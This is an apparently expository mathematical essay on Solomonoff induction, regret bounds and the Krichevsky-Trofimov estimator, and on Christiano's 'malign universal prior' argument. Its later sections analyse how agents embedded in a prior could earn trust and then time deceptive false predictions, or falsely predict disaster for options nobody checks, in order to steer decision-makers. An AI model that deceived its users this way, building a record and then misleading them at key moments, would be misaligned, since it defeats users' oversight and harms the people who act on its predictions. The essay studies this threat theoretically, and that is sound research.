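In April 2025, two readers argued over a version of this question in the comments on Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. The post discusses Christiano's further claim that reasoning agents inside the universal prior could manipulate its predictions. Wyeth had come to take that claim more seriously but still doubted that it holds in practice.

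One commenter, here the defender, proposed a bounded form of Solomonoff induction that gives equal weight to all programs of $N$ bits and runs each for a limited time. Short programs still count for more, because a $k$-bit program is the prefix of a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the $N$-bit strings. The defender claimed that the scheme's total error would exceed that of any sufficiently fast and short predictor by no more than the predictor's complexity. *Proof idea*, a post that describes this kind of bounded induction in more detail, presents the corresponding bounds as claims still to prove.

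The critic objected that a time limit would exclude any simulation of our universe, which takes far too much computation, and that the search would instead find whatever fast program worked, quite possibly a better induction algorithm with its own prior. The defender answered that an inductor running some program is almost never the shortest way to implement that program. The critic replied that even a moderately complex world can easily have a longer description than many kinds of inductor. Neither gave any description lengths, and they then disagreed about whether error bounds would rule out harmful predictions.

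The two claims concern different programs. The defender is describing an inductor that already contains the program it will run. Specifying this combination requires specifying both the program and the inductor, so if the program was already as short as possible, the inductor only adds length. The critic is describing an inductor that starts without any description of the world and finds one from the data. Its length includes nothing about this particular world, but it makes mistakes while it learns, and those mistakes increase its log loss.

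Let $W$ be the length of a direct program for the world, $I$ the length of the inductor, and $q$ the world's cost under the inductor's prior, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the weight the inductor initially gives that world. If the world program has log loss $L$ on the data, its total cost is $W + L$. The inductor's total is at most $I + q + L$, and close to that once the inductor has settled on the right world. The inductor therefore ends up ahead when

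$$W - I > q.$$

The inductor gives the shorter explanation only if it is shorter than the world by more than $q$, the number of bits needed to specify the world under the inductor's prior. Suppose the world's length $W$ is 1,000 bits and the inductor's length $I$ is 300. If $q$ is 600, the inductor's total is 900 bits plus $L$, which is 100 bits less than the world's total. If $q$ is 800, the inductor's total is 100 bits more than the world's, even though the inductor itself is 700 bits shorter. The critic is plausibly right that worlds are often longer than inductors, but this shows only that $W - I$ is positive, not that it exceeds $q$.

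In both cases, the inductor starts with a lead of 700 bits over the world program, and the lead shrinks as the inductor makes errors that the world program avoids. With $q$ at 600, the lead never falls below 100 bits. With $q$ at 800, it runs out when the inductor has lost 700 bits more than the world program, and the direct explanation leads from some later point on. How long that takes depends on how quickly the data distinguish this world from the others the inductor considers.

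The condition is equivalent to $I < W - q$. The right side is the number of bits the inductor's prior saves on this world, compared with writing the world out for $U$, so this saving must exceed the inductor's length. Large savings are rare, which makes the defender's "almost never" precise. Suppose the $2^W$ programs of $W$ bits all describe different worlds. The inductor's weights sum to at most 1, so fewer than $2^{W-I}$ worlds can have a weight above $2^{-(W-I)}$. That is less than one in $2^I$ of them, or less than one in $10^{90}$ for a 300-bit inductor.

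This count would be decisive if the world were a random choice among programs of its length and the language wasted none of them. The tenfold language wastes nearly all of them. Only $2^{1000}$ of its $2^{10{,}000}$ programs of 10,000 bits are tenfold copies, and the interpreter saves about 9,000 bits on each. An inductor with a good prior could likewise save many bits on the worlds that produce data for someone to predict, even if it saved none on almost all others.

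The details of a world program suggest where such savings might come from. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, divides the description of an observer's world into its laws of physics, its starting conditions, and a pointer to the observer's place in it. Without the pointer, the program wouldn't specify which part of the universe to print as the observer's data. Wyeth notes that, under the universal prior, the observations could just as well come from inside a star or from a random dust cloud. Specifying that they come from a sensor on a robot, or from something attached to a brain, takes extra bits.

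Suppose, using invented figures, that the laws take 300 bits, the starting conditions 300 and the pointer 400. An inductor that favors data from sensors might reduce the pointer to 100 bits and leave the rest unchanged. This would save 300 bits, so the indirect explanation would be shorter only if the inductor itself took fewer than 300 bits. No one has measured the real figures. Interpreters of a few hundred bits exist for simple languages, but the inductor would also need a description of sensors, unless it could learn about them from the data using few extra bits.

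The time limit also affects the direct explanation. The critic observed that scientists judge a theory by its own complexity, not counting the approximations they use to work out its consequences. Under a time limit, a direct program often has to include those approximations because the plain simulation is too slow. This can make $W$ much larger than the length of the theory. The defender accepted this and pointed out that most science outside particle physics consists of finding better approximations. But the inductor must meet the same limit, so it can only find worlds, or approximations to them, that it has time to evaluate.

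With unlimited time, the coding argument limits how far ahead the inductor can get. It gives $W \le I + q + d$, where $W$ is the length of the shortest program for the world and $I$ is the length of the program for the inductor's weights. In the example with $q$ at 600, an inductor could lead by 100 bits only if $d$ were at least 100. If $d$ were 40, the inductor's weights and a codeword would make a program for the world of at most 940 bits, so the lead would be at most 40 bits. That is still a factor of about a trillion in weight, but it would hardly affect the predictions, because an inductor that has settled on a world predicts almost the same things as the world program. The 940-bit program also shows that the defender's rule needs a qualification, since the shortest program for a world can contain an inductor's entire prior, as long as it leaves out the inference.

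## When a learner outperforms every fixed hypothesis

One can calculate almost everything for a coin of unknown bias, but not for a realistic world. Even in the coin's case, a simple statistical estimator can outperform every hypothesis that specifies a fixed bias.

### The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator

Laplace's rule starts from a uniform prior over the bias. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, published by its two inventors in 1981, starts from a prior with more weight near 0 and 1. Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*, give the density of this prior and the probability of a 1 after $n$ bits, of which $n_1$ were 1s:

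$$w(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}, \qquad \mathrm{KT}(1\mid x) = \frac{n_1+\tfrac12}{n+1}.$$

Laplace's rule acts as if it had seen one extra 1 and one extra 0 before the data began, and this estimator as if it had seen half of each. It gives 110 a probability of $1/2 \times 3/4 \times 1/6 = 1/16$, while Laplace's rule gives it 1/12. As with Laplace's rule, the order of the bits makes no difference. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) has a closed formula for any alphabet, which for bits becomes

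$$\mathrm{KT}(x) = \frac{\Gamma(n_1+\tfrac12)\,\Gamma(n_0+\tfrac12)}{\pi\,n!},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of 0s and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

Veness and colleagues also restate a known bound on the estimator's regret. For every sequence of $n$ bits and every bias $\theta$,

$$-\log_2 \mathrm{KT}(x) + \log_2\bigl(\theta^{n_1}(1-\theta)^{n_0}\bigr) \le \tfrac12\log_2 n + 1.$$

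The bound holds even against the bias that fits best in hindsight, $n_1/n$. It is exact after one bit, because the estimator gives that bit probability 1/2 and the best bias gives it probability 1. On a million 1s in a row, the estimator's regret is 10.8 bits, compared with 19.9 for Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule does slightly better when the bias is in the middle of its range, by about half a bit near 0.3. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) describes the estimator's bound as optimal and cites a lower bound by Rissanen that also grows in proportion to $\log n$.

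### A bias with a short description

Suppose that the coin gives 1 with probability 1/3. $M_U$ contains this hypothesis directly, with a short code, and it contains the estimator as another component. If the two start with equal weights, the direct hypothesis wins. When about a third of the bits are 1s,

$$\mathrm{KT}(x) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;\left(\tfrac13\right)^{n_1}\left(\tfrac23\right)^{n_0},$$

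so the estimator's posterior share falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Hutter explains where the square root comes from. After $n$ flips one can estimate the bias to within about $1/\sqrt n$, so only a fraction of that order of the estimator's prior is on biases that still fit the data. A learner with $d$ unknown parameters pays this price for each one, and its regret grows as $\tfrac d2\log_2 n$.

After a million flips, the odds against the estimator are about 1,250 to 1 if the frequency of 1s is almost exactly 1/3. They are about 760 to 1 if the number of 1s is one standard deviation (471 flips) away from its expected value. The regret bound limits the odds to at most $2\sqrt n$ to 1, which is 2,000 to 1 here.

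If the direct hypothesis has a code $k$ bits longer than the estimator's, it typically catches up after about $(2/\pi)\,4^k$ flips. That is about 650 flips for 5 bits, 670,000 for 10 bits and 700 billion for 20 bits. Each additional bit in the description of the bias quadruples how long the estimator leads.

The hypothesis that all ravens are black amounts to a bias of exactly 1, which also has a short description. Hutter points out that Laplace's rule can never confirm this hypothesis, because a uniform prior gives any single bias a probability of zero. After 1,000 black ravens out of a population of a million, the rule gives only a 0.1 per cent chance that all the rest are black. If "always black" and Laplace's rule instead start with half the weight each, "always black" has 1001/1002 of the weight after the same 1,000 ravens. The probability that the next raven is not black is then about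 one in a million, compared with about one in a thousand under Laplace's rule alone. If such a raven appears, "always black" is eliminated and Laplace's rule gets all the weight.

### A bias with no finite description

There are only countably many programs, so most numbers between 0 and 1 have digits that no program can compute. One can get an uncomputable bias near 0.3 by keeping the first dozen binary digits of 0.3 and choosing the rest by tossing a fair coin.

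Every fixed hypothesis that a program can state is then slightly wrong. If it is off by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its average regret per flip relative to the true bias $\theta$ is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\ln 2\;\theta(1-\theta)} \text{ bits}.$$

Rounding the bias to ten binary places leaves an error of at most $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. For an error of exactly that size, the average regret per flip is

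$$\frac{2^{-22}}{2\times 0.693\times 0.3\times 0.7} = \frac{2.38\times10^{-7}}{0.291} = 8.19\times10^{-7}\text{ bits},$$

which comes to 0.82 bits over a million flips and 819 over a billion. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, prove inequalities that allow a check without the approximation. They put the figure for a billion flips between about 690 and 920 bits.

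| Flips | Average regret of a bias off by $2^{-11}$ (bits) | Average regret of a bias off by $2^{-21}$ (bits) | Largest possible regret of the estimator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 0.8 | 0.0000008 | 11.0 |
| $10^7$ | 8.2 | 0.000008 | 12.6 |
| $10^9$ | 819 | 0.0008 | 15.9 |
| $10^{12}$ | 819,000 | 0.8 | 20.9 |
| $10^{15}$ | 819 million | 781 | 25.9 |

Over a million flips, the fixed hypothesis is the better predictor. Chance typically moves its regret by about 1.5 bits in either direction, so it may even predict better than the true bias. After about 16 million flips, its average regret exceeds the estimator's maximum regret, and a head start of 100 bits would delay this only until about 140 million flips. Giving the fixed hypothesis ten more binary digits of precision delays it by a factor of about a million. But no finite number of digits prevents it, because any fixed error makes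 the hypothesis's regret grow in proportion to $n$, while the estimator's regret grows only with $\log n$.

Whether such biases exist in nature is debatable. Hutter thinks one can safely ignore sources that no program can compute. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, treats the claim that all probabilities are computable as a philosophical premise that one need not accept. The example hardly depends on whether such biases exist, though. If describing the bias takes 50 bits more than describing the estimator, the direct hypothesis typically needs about $10^{30}$ flips to catch up. The learner would therefore outperform it on any sequence anyone could record, just as it does when the bias has no description.

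### Ever finer approximations, taken together

The comparison so far is unfair to the fixed hypotheses, because $M_U$ contains all of them and can shift its weight to more precise ones as the data accumulate. In Poland and Hutter's analysis, the leading fixed hypothesis is the one with the lowest sum of description length and misfit to the data. For a million flips, ten binary digits are about right. They take 10 bits to write down, and the remaining error adds at most 0.8 bits on average. For a billion flips, 15 digits and the remaining error come to 15.8 bits. The estimator's limits are almost the same by this measure, at 11.0 and 15.9 bits.

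The remaining bits specify the precision, since a program with a fixed number of digits has to indicate where they end. Suppose the hypotheses with $m$ digits have a total weight of $1/(m(m+1))$, divided equally among the $2^m$ possible values. These totals sum to 1 over all $m$. Specifying the precision then takes $\log_2 110 = 6.8$ bits for ten digits and $\log_2 240 = 7.9$ bits for 15.

Taken together, the approximations do better than that. Once the spacing between neighbouring values is comparable to the uncertainty that $n$ flips leave, a set of evenly spaced biases predicts almost exactly as a uniform prior does, which is to say like Laplace's rule. This happens at about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ digits and at every finer precision. The hypotheses with $M$ or more digits have a total weight of

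$$\sum_{m\ge M}\frac{1}{m(m+1)} = \frac1M,$$

so together they lose at most about $\log_2 M$ bits more than Laplace's rule. Subtracting the half bit by which Laplace's rule beats the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator near 0.3 gives their deficit relative to the estimator.

| Flips | Digits needed ($M$) | Cost of the precision, $\log_2 M$ (bits) | Deficit relative to the estimator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
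| $10^6$ | 10 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| $10^9$ | 15 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| $10^{12}$ | 20 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

After a trillion flips, the learner has improved its odds against all the approximations combined by a factor of only about 14. The deficit grows without limit for almost every bias, because the weights have a finite sum, which leaves less and less for finer approximations. But it would take more than $10^{880}$ flips to reach ten bits. A learner that draws a bias at the start avoids this deficit because it reads more digits whenever it needs them and never has to mark where they end.

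So the learner outperforms every fixed hypothesis by a wide margin but barely outperforms all of them combined. Whether the learner or the collection of fixed hypotheses has more weight in $M_U$ depends mostly on the reference machine's codes, and it hardly affects the predictions, since both predict nearly the same thing. As in the coding argument for learners in general, a learner differs little from a collection of direct hypotheses.

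Similar results hold for sources other than coins. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) notes that a mixture over a dense set of parameter values, such as all finite binary fractions, also predicts sources whose next bit depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Ryabko proves that, for any set of sources and any predictor, some mixture of countably many sources from the set has an expected log loss over $n$ bits at most about $8\log n$ higher than the predictor's. This holds whichever source in the set generates the data. For a million bits the bound is about 160 bits, far more than the three bits in the coin example, but the theorem assumes nothing about the set.

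### A coin whose bias changes

Ryabko's theorem requires the source to belong to the set. A coin whose bias changes from 0.3 to 0.7 halfway through $2^{20}$ flips (about a million) is outside the set of fixed biases. The best fixed bias in hindsight is close to 1/2, and its regret relative to the true source is about 124,000 bits. No mixture of fixed biases can do better, because an average of probabilities never exceeds the largest of them. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator is such a mixture, so its regret is at least as large.

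Partition tree weighting, developed by Veness and colleagues, handles this case by averaging over many ways of cutting the data into segments and running a fresh estimator on each segment. A single cut in the middle has a prior weight of 1/8, which adds 3 bits to the regret, and the estimators on the two halves add at most 10.5 bits each, for a total of at most 24 bits. If the change doesn't line up well with the method's grid of cuts, the general bound is about 430 bits, still a tiny fraction of 124,000. The method is a mixture of mixtures with a short program, so its weight in $M_U$ overtakes the plain estimator's.

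Ryabko (2016) reports in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* that for some sets of predictors, an outside predictor does as well as the best member in the long run, while every Bayesian mixture over the set keeps losing a fixed amount per step. Such a set has to be uncountable, because the ordinary regret bound rules this out for countable sets. It therefore can't happen with the components of $M_U$, which are countable.

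### Hutter's theorem on continuous mixtures

When the coin's bias has no finite description, the true source is not a component of $M_U$, and the usual guarantee for computable sources doesn't apply. Hutter proves that even then, an ordinary statistical method, which averages over a continuum of biases, can't beat the universal prior by more than a constant.

Let $\xi$ be any computable mixture over a continuous family. The mixture is usually computable even if most of its members are not. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, for instance, averages over all biases, yet its predictions are simple fractions. For any source $\mu$, computable or not, the expected regret of $M_U$ relative to $\mu$ splits into two parts:

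$$\mathbb{E}\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{M_U(x)} = \mathbb{E}\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)} + \mathbb{E}\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{M_U(x)} \le \mathbb{E}\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)} + K(\xi) + \text{constant}.$$

The first step only inserts $\xi$ into the ratio. The second treats the whole mixture as one component of $M_U$, with a weight of about $2^{-K(\xi)}$, and applies the regret bound to it. The proof doesn't require a program for $\mu$, and it also works for any other computable predictor, including partition tree weighting. So if some computable predictor's average regret per bit tends to zero on a source, $M_U$'s does too.

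Suppose $U$ has a 100-bit code for the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator. On a billion flips of a coin with any bias, the log loss of $M_U$ is then at most 116 bits more than that of the true bias. Each prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.029 bits to the expected regret, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 4,000 out of a billion.

Hutter concludes that $M_U$ is at least as good as all computable mixtures over continuous families. On sources with a short description, it is clearly better in the long run, because its regret stays finite while the estimator's regret keeps growing. For a bias with no short description, the theorem shows only that $M_U$ is not much worse. In the example, the theorem allows $M_U$ an extra loss of 100 bits, and the estimator's own regret bound reaches that only after about $10^{59}$ flips.

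The estimator's share in $M_U$ also converges to a positive value for almost every bias. Suppose someone draws the bias at random from the estimator's prior and then flips the coin. As with Laplace's rule, this process has the same probabilities as the estimator, so the estimator is a direct hypothesis about how the data arise. By the earlier convergence argument for data from a computable source, its share then settles at a positive value with probability 1. Its share tends to zero for computable biases, such as 1/3, but the chance of drawing any of them is zero.

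## Reasoning agents as embedded priors

The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator predicts coins well because its inventors chose a good prior for coins. Christiano argues that a program can also contain a good prior because intelligent beings simulated inside it worked one out. He first made the argument in a 2016 blog post, and in 2020 he gave it as a reason to expect indirect explanations to dominate. Others discuss it as the claim that the universal prior is "malign", because such beings might deliberately distort some predictions.

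### From random programs to reasoning agents

Christiano argues that drawing a random program is a poor way to form expectations, even in a sensible language. An intelligent agent who knew nothing about its particular world could do better just by thinking. It could drop every hypothesis that fails to explain its own existence, as well as those under which its choices make no difference. It could also consider which ways of specifying a world are likely, instead of favoring whatever a programming language happens to make short. Christiano thinks the resulting prior would give the real world a much higher probability than $M_U$ does.

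He also claims that such an agent takes few bits to specify, compared with how improbable realistic data are under $M_U$. The program doesn't have to describe the agent's mind explicitly. As Xu notes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, $M_U$ ignores running time, so a program that simulates a whole universe from its beginning may be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, whose starting conditions are more complicated. A short program that simulates simple physics might, after an enormous number of steps, produce life and then a civilisation. If the program prints the state of part of that world, and the civilisation controls that part, the civilisation chooses the output.

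The rest of the program's input is random, so the inhabitants can use chance events in their world to draw a hypothesis from their own prior and print the data it predicts. The output then has the same distribution as their prior, as with the first machine for Laplace's rule, so that prior becomes a component of $M_U$. If the inhabitants' prior is much better than $M_U$ and the program is short, this component will eventually have most of the weight.

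Christiano suggests that agents in such a world might make predictions because they care about what happens in other worlds, including worlds where someone makes decisions using $M_U$. Being right most of the time would give them influence over those decisions. Xu adds that some agents might simply want to predict well.

### How many bits better reasoning could save

The premise that an agent's description is short compared with the improbability of the data is too weak. An inductor of $I$ bits gives the shorter explanation only if its prior saves more than $I$ bits in describing the world, as the earlier comparison of inductors and world programs showed.

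For the kind of reasoning Christiano describes, one can say exactly what the saving is. Let $C$ be the set of data records that someone might collect and want to predict, and suppose that $M_U$ gives this set a total probability of $2^{-A}$. An agent who starts from $M_U$ and discards everything outside $C$ gives each remaining record $x$ the probability

$$M_U(x \mid C) = \frac{M_U(x)}{M_U(C)} = 2^A M_U(x).$$

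The saving is $A$ bits, so the agent's branch outweighs the direct explanation if $I < A$. If only one part in $10^{30}$ of $M_U$'s weight is on data that anyone would want to predict, $A$ is about 100.

Xu guesses that roughly one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a reference machine that gives the agents' own world an especially short description, and that roughly one decision in a thousand is important enough for the agents to care about. By concentrating on those cases, the agents gain 20 to 30 bits from the choice of machine and another 10 from the choice of decision.

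Xu estimates the length of the agents' program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The shortest known program he cites for its rules takes 6 bytes. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for a rule specifying which cell to print and when. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The 6-byte program depends on a language that suits the task. In another language he mentions, the rules take 96 bytes, which would raise the total to about 106 bytes, or 850 bits. Nobody has shown that any starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square leads to intelligent life.

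On these figures the agents would lose, since 128 bits is more than the 30 to 40 they save. Xu instead compares the 128 bits with the roughly one million bytes of information that he thinks the observations would contain by the time someone made an important decision with $M_U$. He says this leaves nearly a million bytes for specifying further properties of the agents' world that make them more likely to target this decision. But specifying each property also takes bits, and doing so helps only if it saves more bits than it uses. Both routes have to account for the same observations, so most of the million bytes cancels out of the comparison.

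However, Xu's figure of 30 to 40 bits may leave out most of the saving, because it covers only the choice of machine and the importance of the decision. $C$ also excludes every program that prints noise, arithmetic or the temperature inside a star. Christiano's 2016 post suggests that, among programs that do anything interesting, those in which agents try to control the output have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight. If that is right, a further saving of 30 bits would be enough to make the weights equal. The argument depends on $A$, and no one has a good estimate of it.

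### Could a program contain the better prior without the agent?

If the agent's improvement amounts to discarding everything outside $C$, a program without an agent could do the same. It would draw random programs, run them, and keep only those whose output is data that someone uses for an important prediction. This program would save the same $A$ bits as the agent. If it takes $D$ bits, the agent's branch outweighs it only when $I < D$.

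Christiano replies that specifying a prior inside itself typically takes far more bits than specifying a world that produces agents. He says that even simple interpreters are much longer than the simplest universes written in the same language. He expects that Turing machines with two to four states can produce worlds rich enough for life. The instruction table of a machine with four states and two symbols has eight entries of four bits each, or 32 bits in total. Penrose's universal machine takes 5,495 bits, although much shorter ones may exist. A program without agents also has to define "data that someone uses for an important prediction", while agents may come up with that idea on their own.

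In an exchange with Christiano, one opponent of the argument replied that agents face the same overhead. A world that can support intelligent life can also support general computation, so simple worlds might just as easily develop a mechanism that computes the better prior without anyone intending it. The analogy seems weak for this computation, since natural selection favours agents but nothing similar favours a mechanism that picks out the data other people care about.

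The opponent also estimated how many bits each step would take. A world that produces agents would take 18 bits, and having that world print nothing before they are ready would take another 18. A correct guess about how to control the output would take 40, and a decision to print the better prior would take 15, for a total of 91. The program without agents would take 30. After Christiano's replies the opponent lowered the 40 to 25, but the agents still needed 46 more bits than the program without them, which puts the odds against them at about 70 trillion to one. However, the range for the program without agents ran from 18 to 100 bits, and the low ends of the agents' ranges add up to only 43.

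Christiano thought it extremely likely that the order was reversed. He argued that whatever pattern a program searches for to find important predictions, a sophisticated civilisation could build another that a shorter program would find. Neither side wrote out such a program, and the disagreement over $I$ and $D$ still rests on intuition.

### Controlling an output that no one can see

The inhabitants of a simulated world can study its physics, but they cannot learn from observation which part of the world the program prints. The opponent considered this fatal. For every program that prints 1 under some condition, an equally short one prints 0 instead, so the inhabitants cannot know which action produces which bit.

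A wrong guess matters less than this suggests. Suppose the inhabitants choose the convention that a lit beacon means 1. Half the programs use the opposite convention, so they output the data with every bit reversed and drop out at the first bit. The other half print the right data and stay in, so the penalty for the uncertainty is one bit. In general, if their arrangement matches a thousandth of the possible output rules, by weight, the penalty is 10 bits. The inhabitants can also prepare many parts of their world at once. Xu suggests that in the Game of Life they would concentrate on cells near the original pattern, because a rule that picks out those cells is short.

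Christiano compares this with the direct explanation, which also needs an output rule. That rule has to pick out one camera on one planet and turn the magnetic state of a hard drive into bits, and nobody designed the camera to make the rule short. Christiano expects the rules that read something the inhabitants built for that purpose to have far more weight than the rules that read the camera.

Timing raises a similar issue. If the program starts printing at the first step, everything it prints before anyone evolves will fail to match the data. If it starts later, it has to specify the step. A typical number around $10^{18}$ takes about 60 bits to specify, but $2^{60}$ takes only a few, and the inhabitants can prepare to start at a round number like that. The camera's program has to start when someone switched on the camera, which is unlikely to be at a round number.

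Another difficulty is that $M_U$ is not computable. The blogger nostalgebraist asks in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) how beings in a computable world could search for places where someone uses $M_U$, since no computable world contains such a place. They could study only approximations, whose consequences they can predict but which they might not affect. They do affect $M_U$, but they cannot predict the consequences. Simulating a user's world would not help much either if that world in turn simulates theirs. Their copy of the user's world would always run behind the original, so by the time they saw someone read an output bit, they would have produced that bit long ago.

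One commenter on the post replied that influence rarely requires a full simulation. For example, an expert who is one of a government's ten advisers can guess what will persuade it without building a copy of it. Nostalgebraist answered that nested approximations might go wrong in ways that a small error at one level does not reveal. The commenter pointed to chess programs, which can play quite well even if they treat the moves deep in their search as random, but neither claimed to have settled whether the nested case behaves like chess.

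The objection applies more to manipulation than to prediction. Agents who only want to print plausible sensor data do not need to compute $M_U$. They can generate random programs by flipping coins and keep the ones that contain observers, as Christiano suggests they would if they had enough computing power.

### What the agents' world has to be like

Wyeth collects further conditions in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. The agents' world must be simple to compute, or describing it cancels the saving in program length. It must also produce intelligence by itself. If the program has to spell out what intelligence is, a shorter program could use that description to locate the predictor in the real world directly.

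Intelligence must also arise early, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits, a problem Wyeth credits the researcher Abram Demski with noticing. Round numbers take fewer bits to specify, as with the start of the output, but they help only if the agents are in control at one of the round dates. A program that instead waits until it detects intelligent life must contain a test for intelligent life, which again takes extra bits to specify.

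The world also needs a lot of computing power, because its inhabitants have to work out what observers in many other worlds will see. And the inhabitants must care enough about those worlds to spend resources on them. Wyeth suspects that caring about this rests on a philosophical mistake. Christiano replies to doubts of this kind that rarity adds only a small penalty when measured in bits. If one civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt, the penalty is 10 bits. A civilisation that finds the project takes too many resources could choose at random and go ahead one time in a hundred, which adds about 7 bits. But these penalties add up, and five independent conditions that each hold one time in a thousand add 50 bits, which is more than the whole saving in Xu's figures.

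If several such civilisations exist, they may want different things, and their distortions could then cancel out unless they coordinate. Wyeth doubts that they could reason about each other well enough to do so. Xu thinks the simplest civilisation would often dominate, since weight falls exponentially with program length. A civilisation whose program is 10 bits shorter than its nearest rival's has about a thousand times the weight.

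Wyeth adds two conditions for the predictor. Its own world should be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise the agents would have to consider far more possibilities. If the agents use threats or promises to influence the predictor, it must also be able to reason about them. He thinks that even if all the conditions hold, the agents' hypothesis does not start far ahead of the alternatives, and that it loses weight as time passes without any interference.

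### Why Wyeth takes the argument seriously

Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought $M_U$ was a proper way to weigh evidence. He reasoned that if it assigns a high probability to being in someone's simulation, then people should believe they are probably in one, and this wouldn't be an attack. He changed his mind after conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat.

He was persuaded because $M_U$ gives no special weight to data that reach a predictor inside the world. People know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it, probably a brain or a computer with sensors. The definition of $M_U$ doesn't include this knowledge, so a direct program for our world needs a long pointer to the sensor. Agents who care only about decision-makers don't have to specify most of that pointer, because they already focus on planets with life. Intelligence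 is also widespread in the agents' world, so it should have a short description given that world's physics.

Under $M_U$, hypotheses thus lose prior weight for specifying a fact that every user of it already knows, and an embedded prior that includes the fact has an advantage. Wyeth compares the resulting inference to an argument for God: it is surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe with you in mind. He had assumed Solomonoff induction would give this argument negligible weight, but now believes it would give it more weight than people do.

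A long review posted under Xu's article gives a similar diagnosis but draws a stronger conclusion. The reviewer thinks the details of Solomonoff induction hardly matter, and that the problem would affect any predictor that favours simple explanations, frames its hypotheses as claims about its own observations, and reasons well enough to work out what other simple worlds contain. The reviewer illustrates this with a story and leaves a formal analysis for later.

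### What error bounds settle

The regret bound still applies even if an agent's branch gets most of the weight. If a direct program of $W$ bits predicts the data perfectly, $M_U$'s total log loss is at most $W$ bits, whatever the agents do. As with the false programs that switched from 1s to 0s, the bound limits the total loss but not when the losses occur, and here agents can choose the timing.

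Suppose the direct program predicts every bit correctly, and the agents' branch does too until it leads by 20 bits. Its share of the weight is then all but one part in a million. If the agents then assign probability 1 to an outcome that does not occur, $M_U$ gives the true outcome a probability of about one in a million and loses 20 bits. The weight of the agents' branch drops to zero, and the direct program dominates the predictions. If $W$ is 1,000, the bound allows many losses of this size. Averaged over a million predictions, a single 20-bit loss is 0.00002 bits per prediction, which would be hard to notice.

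The agents could also use up their lead gradually, by giving the true outcome a probability of 1/32 on four occasions. Each time, their branch loses 5 bits relative to the direct program, and after the fourth the two have equal weight. $M_U$ gives the true outcome a probability of at most about 6 per cent on all four occasions, yet its total loss is only 19 bits.

A program that predicts well and then makes false predictions is longer than one that only predicts well if the switch is written into it. Xu points out that the agents' program contains no such instruction. Its inhabitants decide when to deviate, just as they decide everything else, so the program stays the same length. The penalty comes instead from the chance that they decide differently. If they are equally likely to deviate at any of a thousand moments, their branch assigns a probability of only about 1/1000 to a deviation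 at each moment.

Wyeth uses a counting argument to limit such deviations. He expects them at moments with short descriptions, and fewer than 1,024 moments have a description shorter than 10 bits. Such moments become rarer over time, so the predictor should eventually learn that no one is interfering. But the complexity of the date grows very slowly, and he accepts that the possibility of interference could affect predictions for many years, especially around important events.

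In the comments on Wyeth's post, the defender of bounded Solomonoff induction argued that the error bounds rule out harmful behaviour by the programs it finds. The critic replied that a program with its own goals can also have a very low total error, and can wait indefinitely before making the false prediction that serves those goals. The critic said that an argument showing otherwise might be worth $400, and the thread ends without one.

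The defender's position is right for some uses. If every prediction matters about equally and mistakes are recoverable, the bound limits the total harm. With $W$ at 1,000, at most 1,000 predictions can give the true bit a probability of one half or less. If someone makes a billion predictions and acts on one chosen secretly at random, the chance of acting on a bad one is at most one in a million. This guarantee fails if the agents can recognise the prediction that matters, and a single mistake there may be irreversible.

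The bound also covers only predictions that are later checked against the data. The critic mentions predictions about actions that the user is unlikely to take, which may never be checked. Suppose a user asks what would happen under each of two plans, and the agents falsely predict a disaster under the better one. The user picks the other plan, so nobody sees how the better one would have turned out, and the agents' branch loses no weight.

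### An outer prior that no embedded prior beats

As a remedy, Christiano proposes starting with a better prior. If the outer prior already reflects everything an agent could work out by reasoning, an agent inside it has no advantage to exploit. He thinks this is roughly how people's beliefs work. It seems absurd to conclude that the world is the dream of a rational being, because there is no reason for that being's prior to give the real world a higher probability than the right prior does.

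The supermartingale argument used earlier for convergence supports this. Let $P$ be the outer prior and $w$ the initial weight of a prior embedded in it. If the data follow $P$, the embedded prior's posterior weight is never expected to rise, and by a standard inequality the chance that it ever reaches one half is at most $2w$. For $w = 2^{-30}$, this chance is less than one in 500 million.

This limit holds for every prior, including $M_U$. So if agents are likely to take over $M_U$, real data cannot be typical of what $M_U$ produces. Real data belong to the set $C$ of data that someone wants to predict, which has probability $2^{-A}$. Within $C$, a takeover can be up to $2^A$ times as likely, so the limit becomes $2w \cdot 2^A$. With $w = 2^{-30}$, this limit is 1 in 512 for $A = 20$, but for $A = 40$ it is above 1 and so has no effect. The remedy amounts to building the restriction to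 $C$, and anything else an agent would think of, into $P$ itself, so that real data no longer differ in this way from what $P$ typically produces.

This wouldn't remove embedded priors. If $P$ is universal, the floor on posterior shares still applies, so every universal prior inside it always keeps some weight. The aim is only to keep that weight small on the data that matter. Putnam's argument also shows that any prior someone actually runs can be beaten on some sequence. Christiano asks only that no embedded prior predictably beat it, as judged by the beliefs people would endorse.

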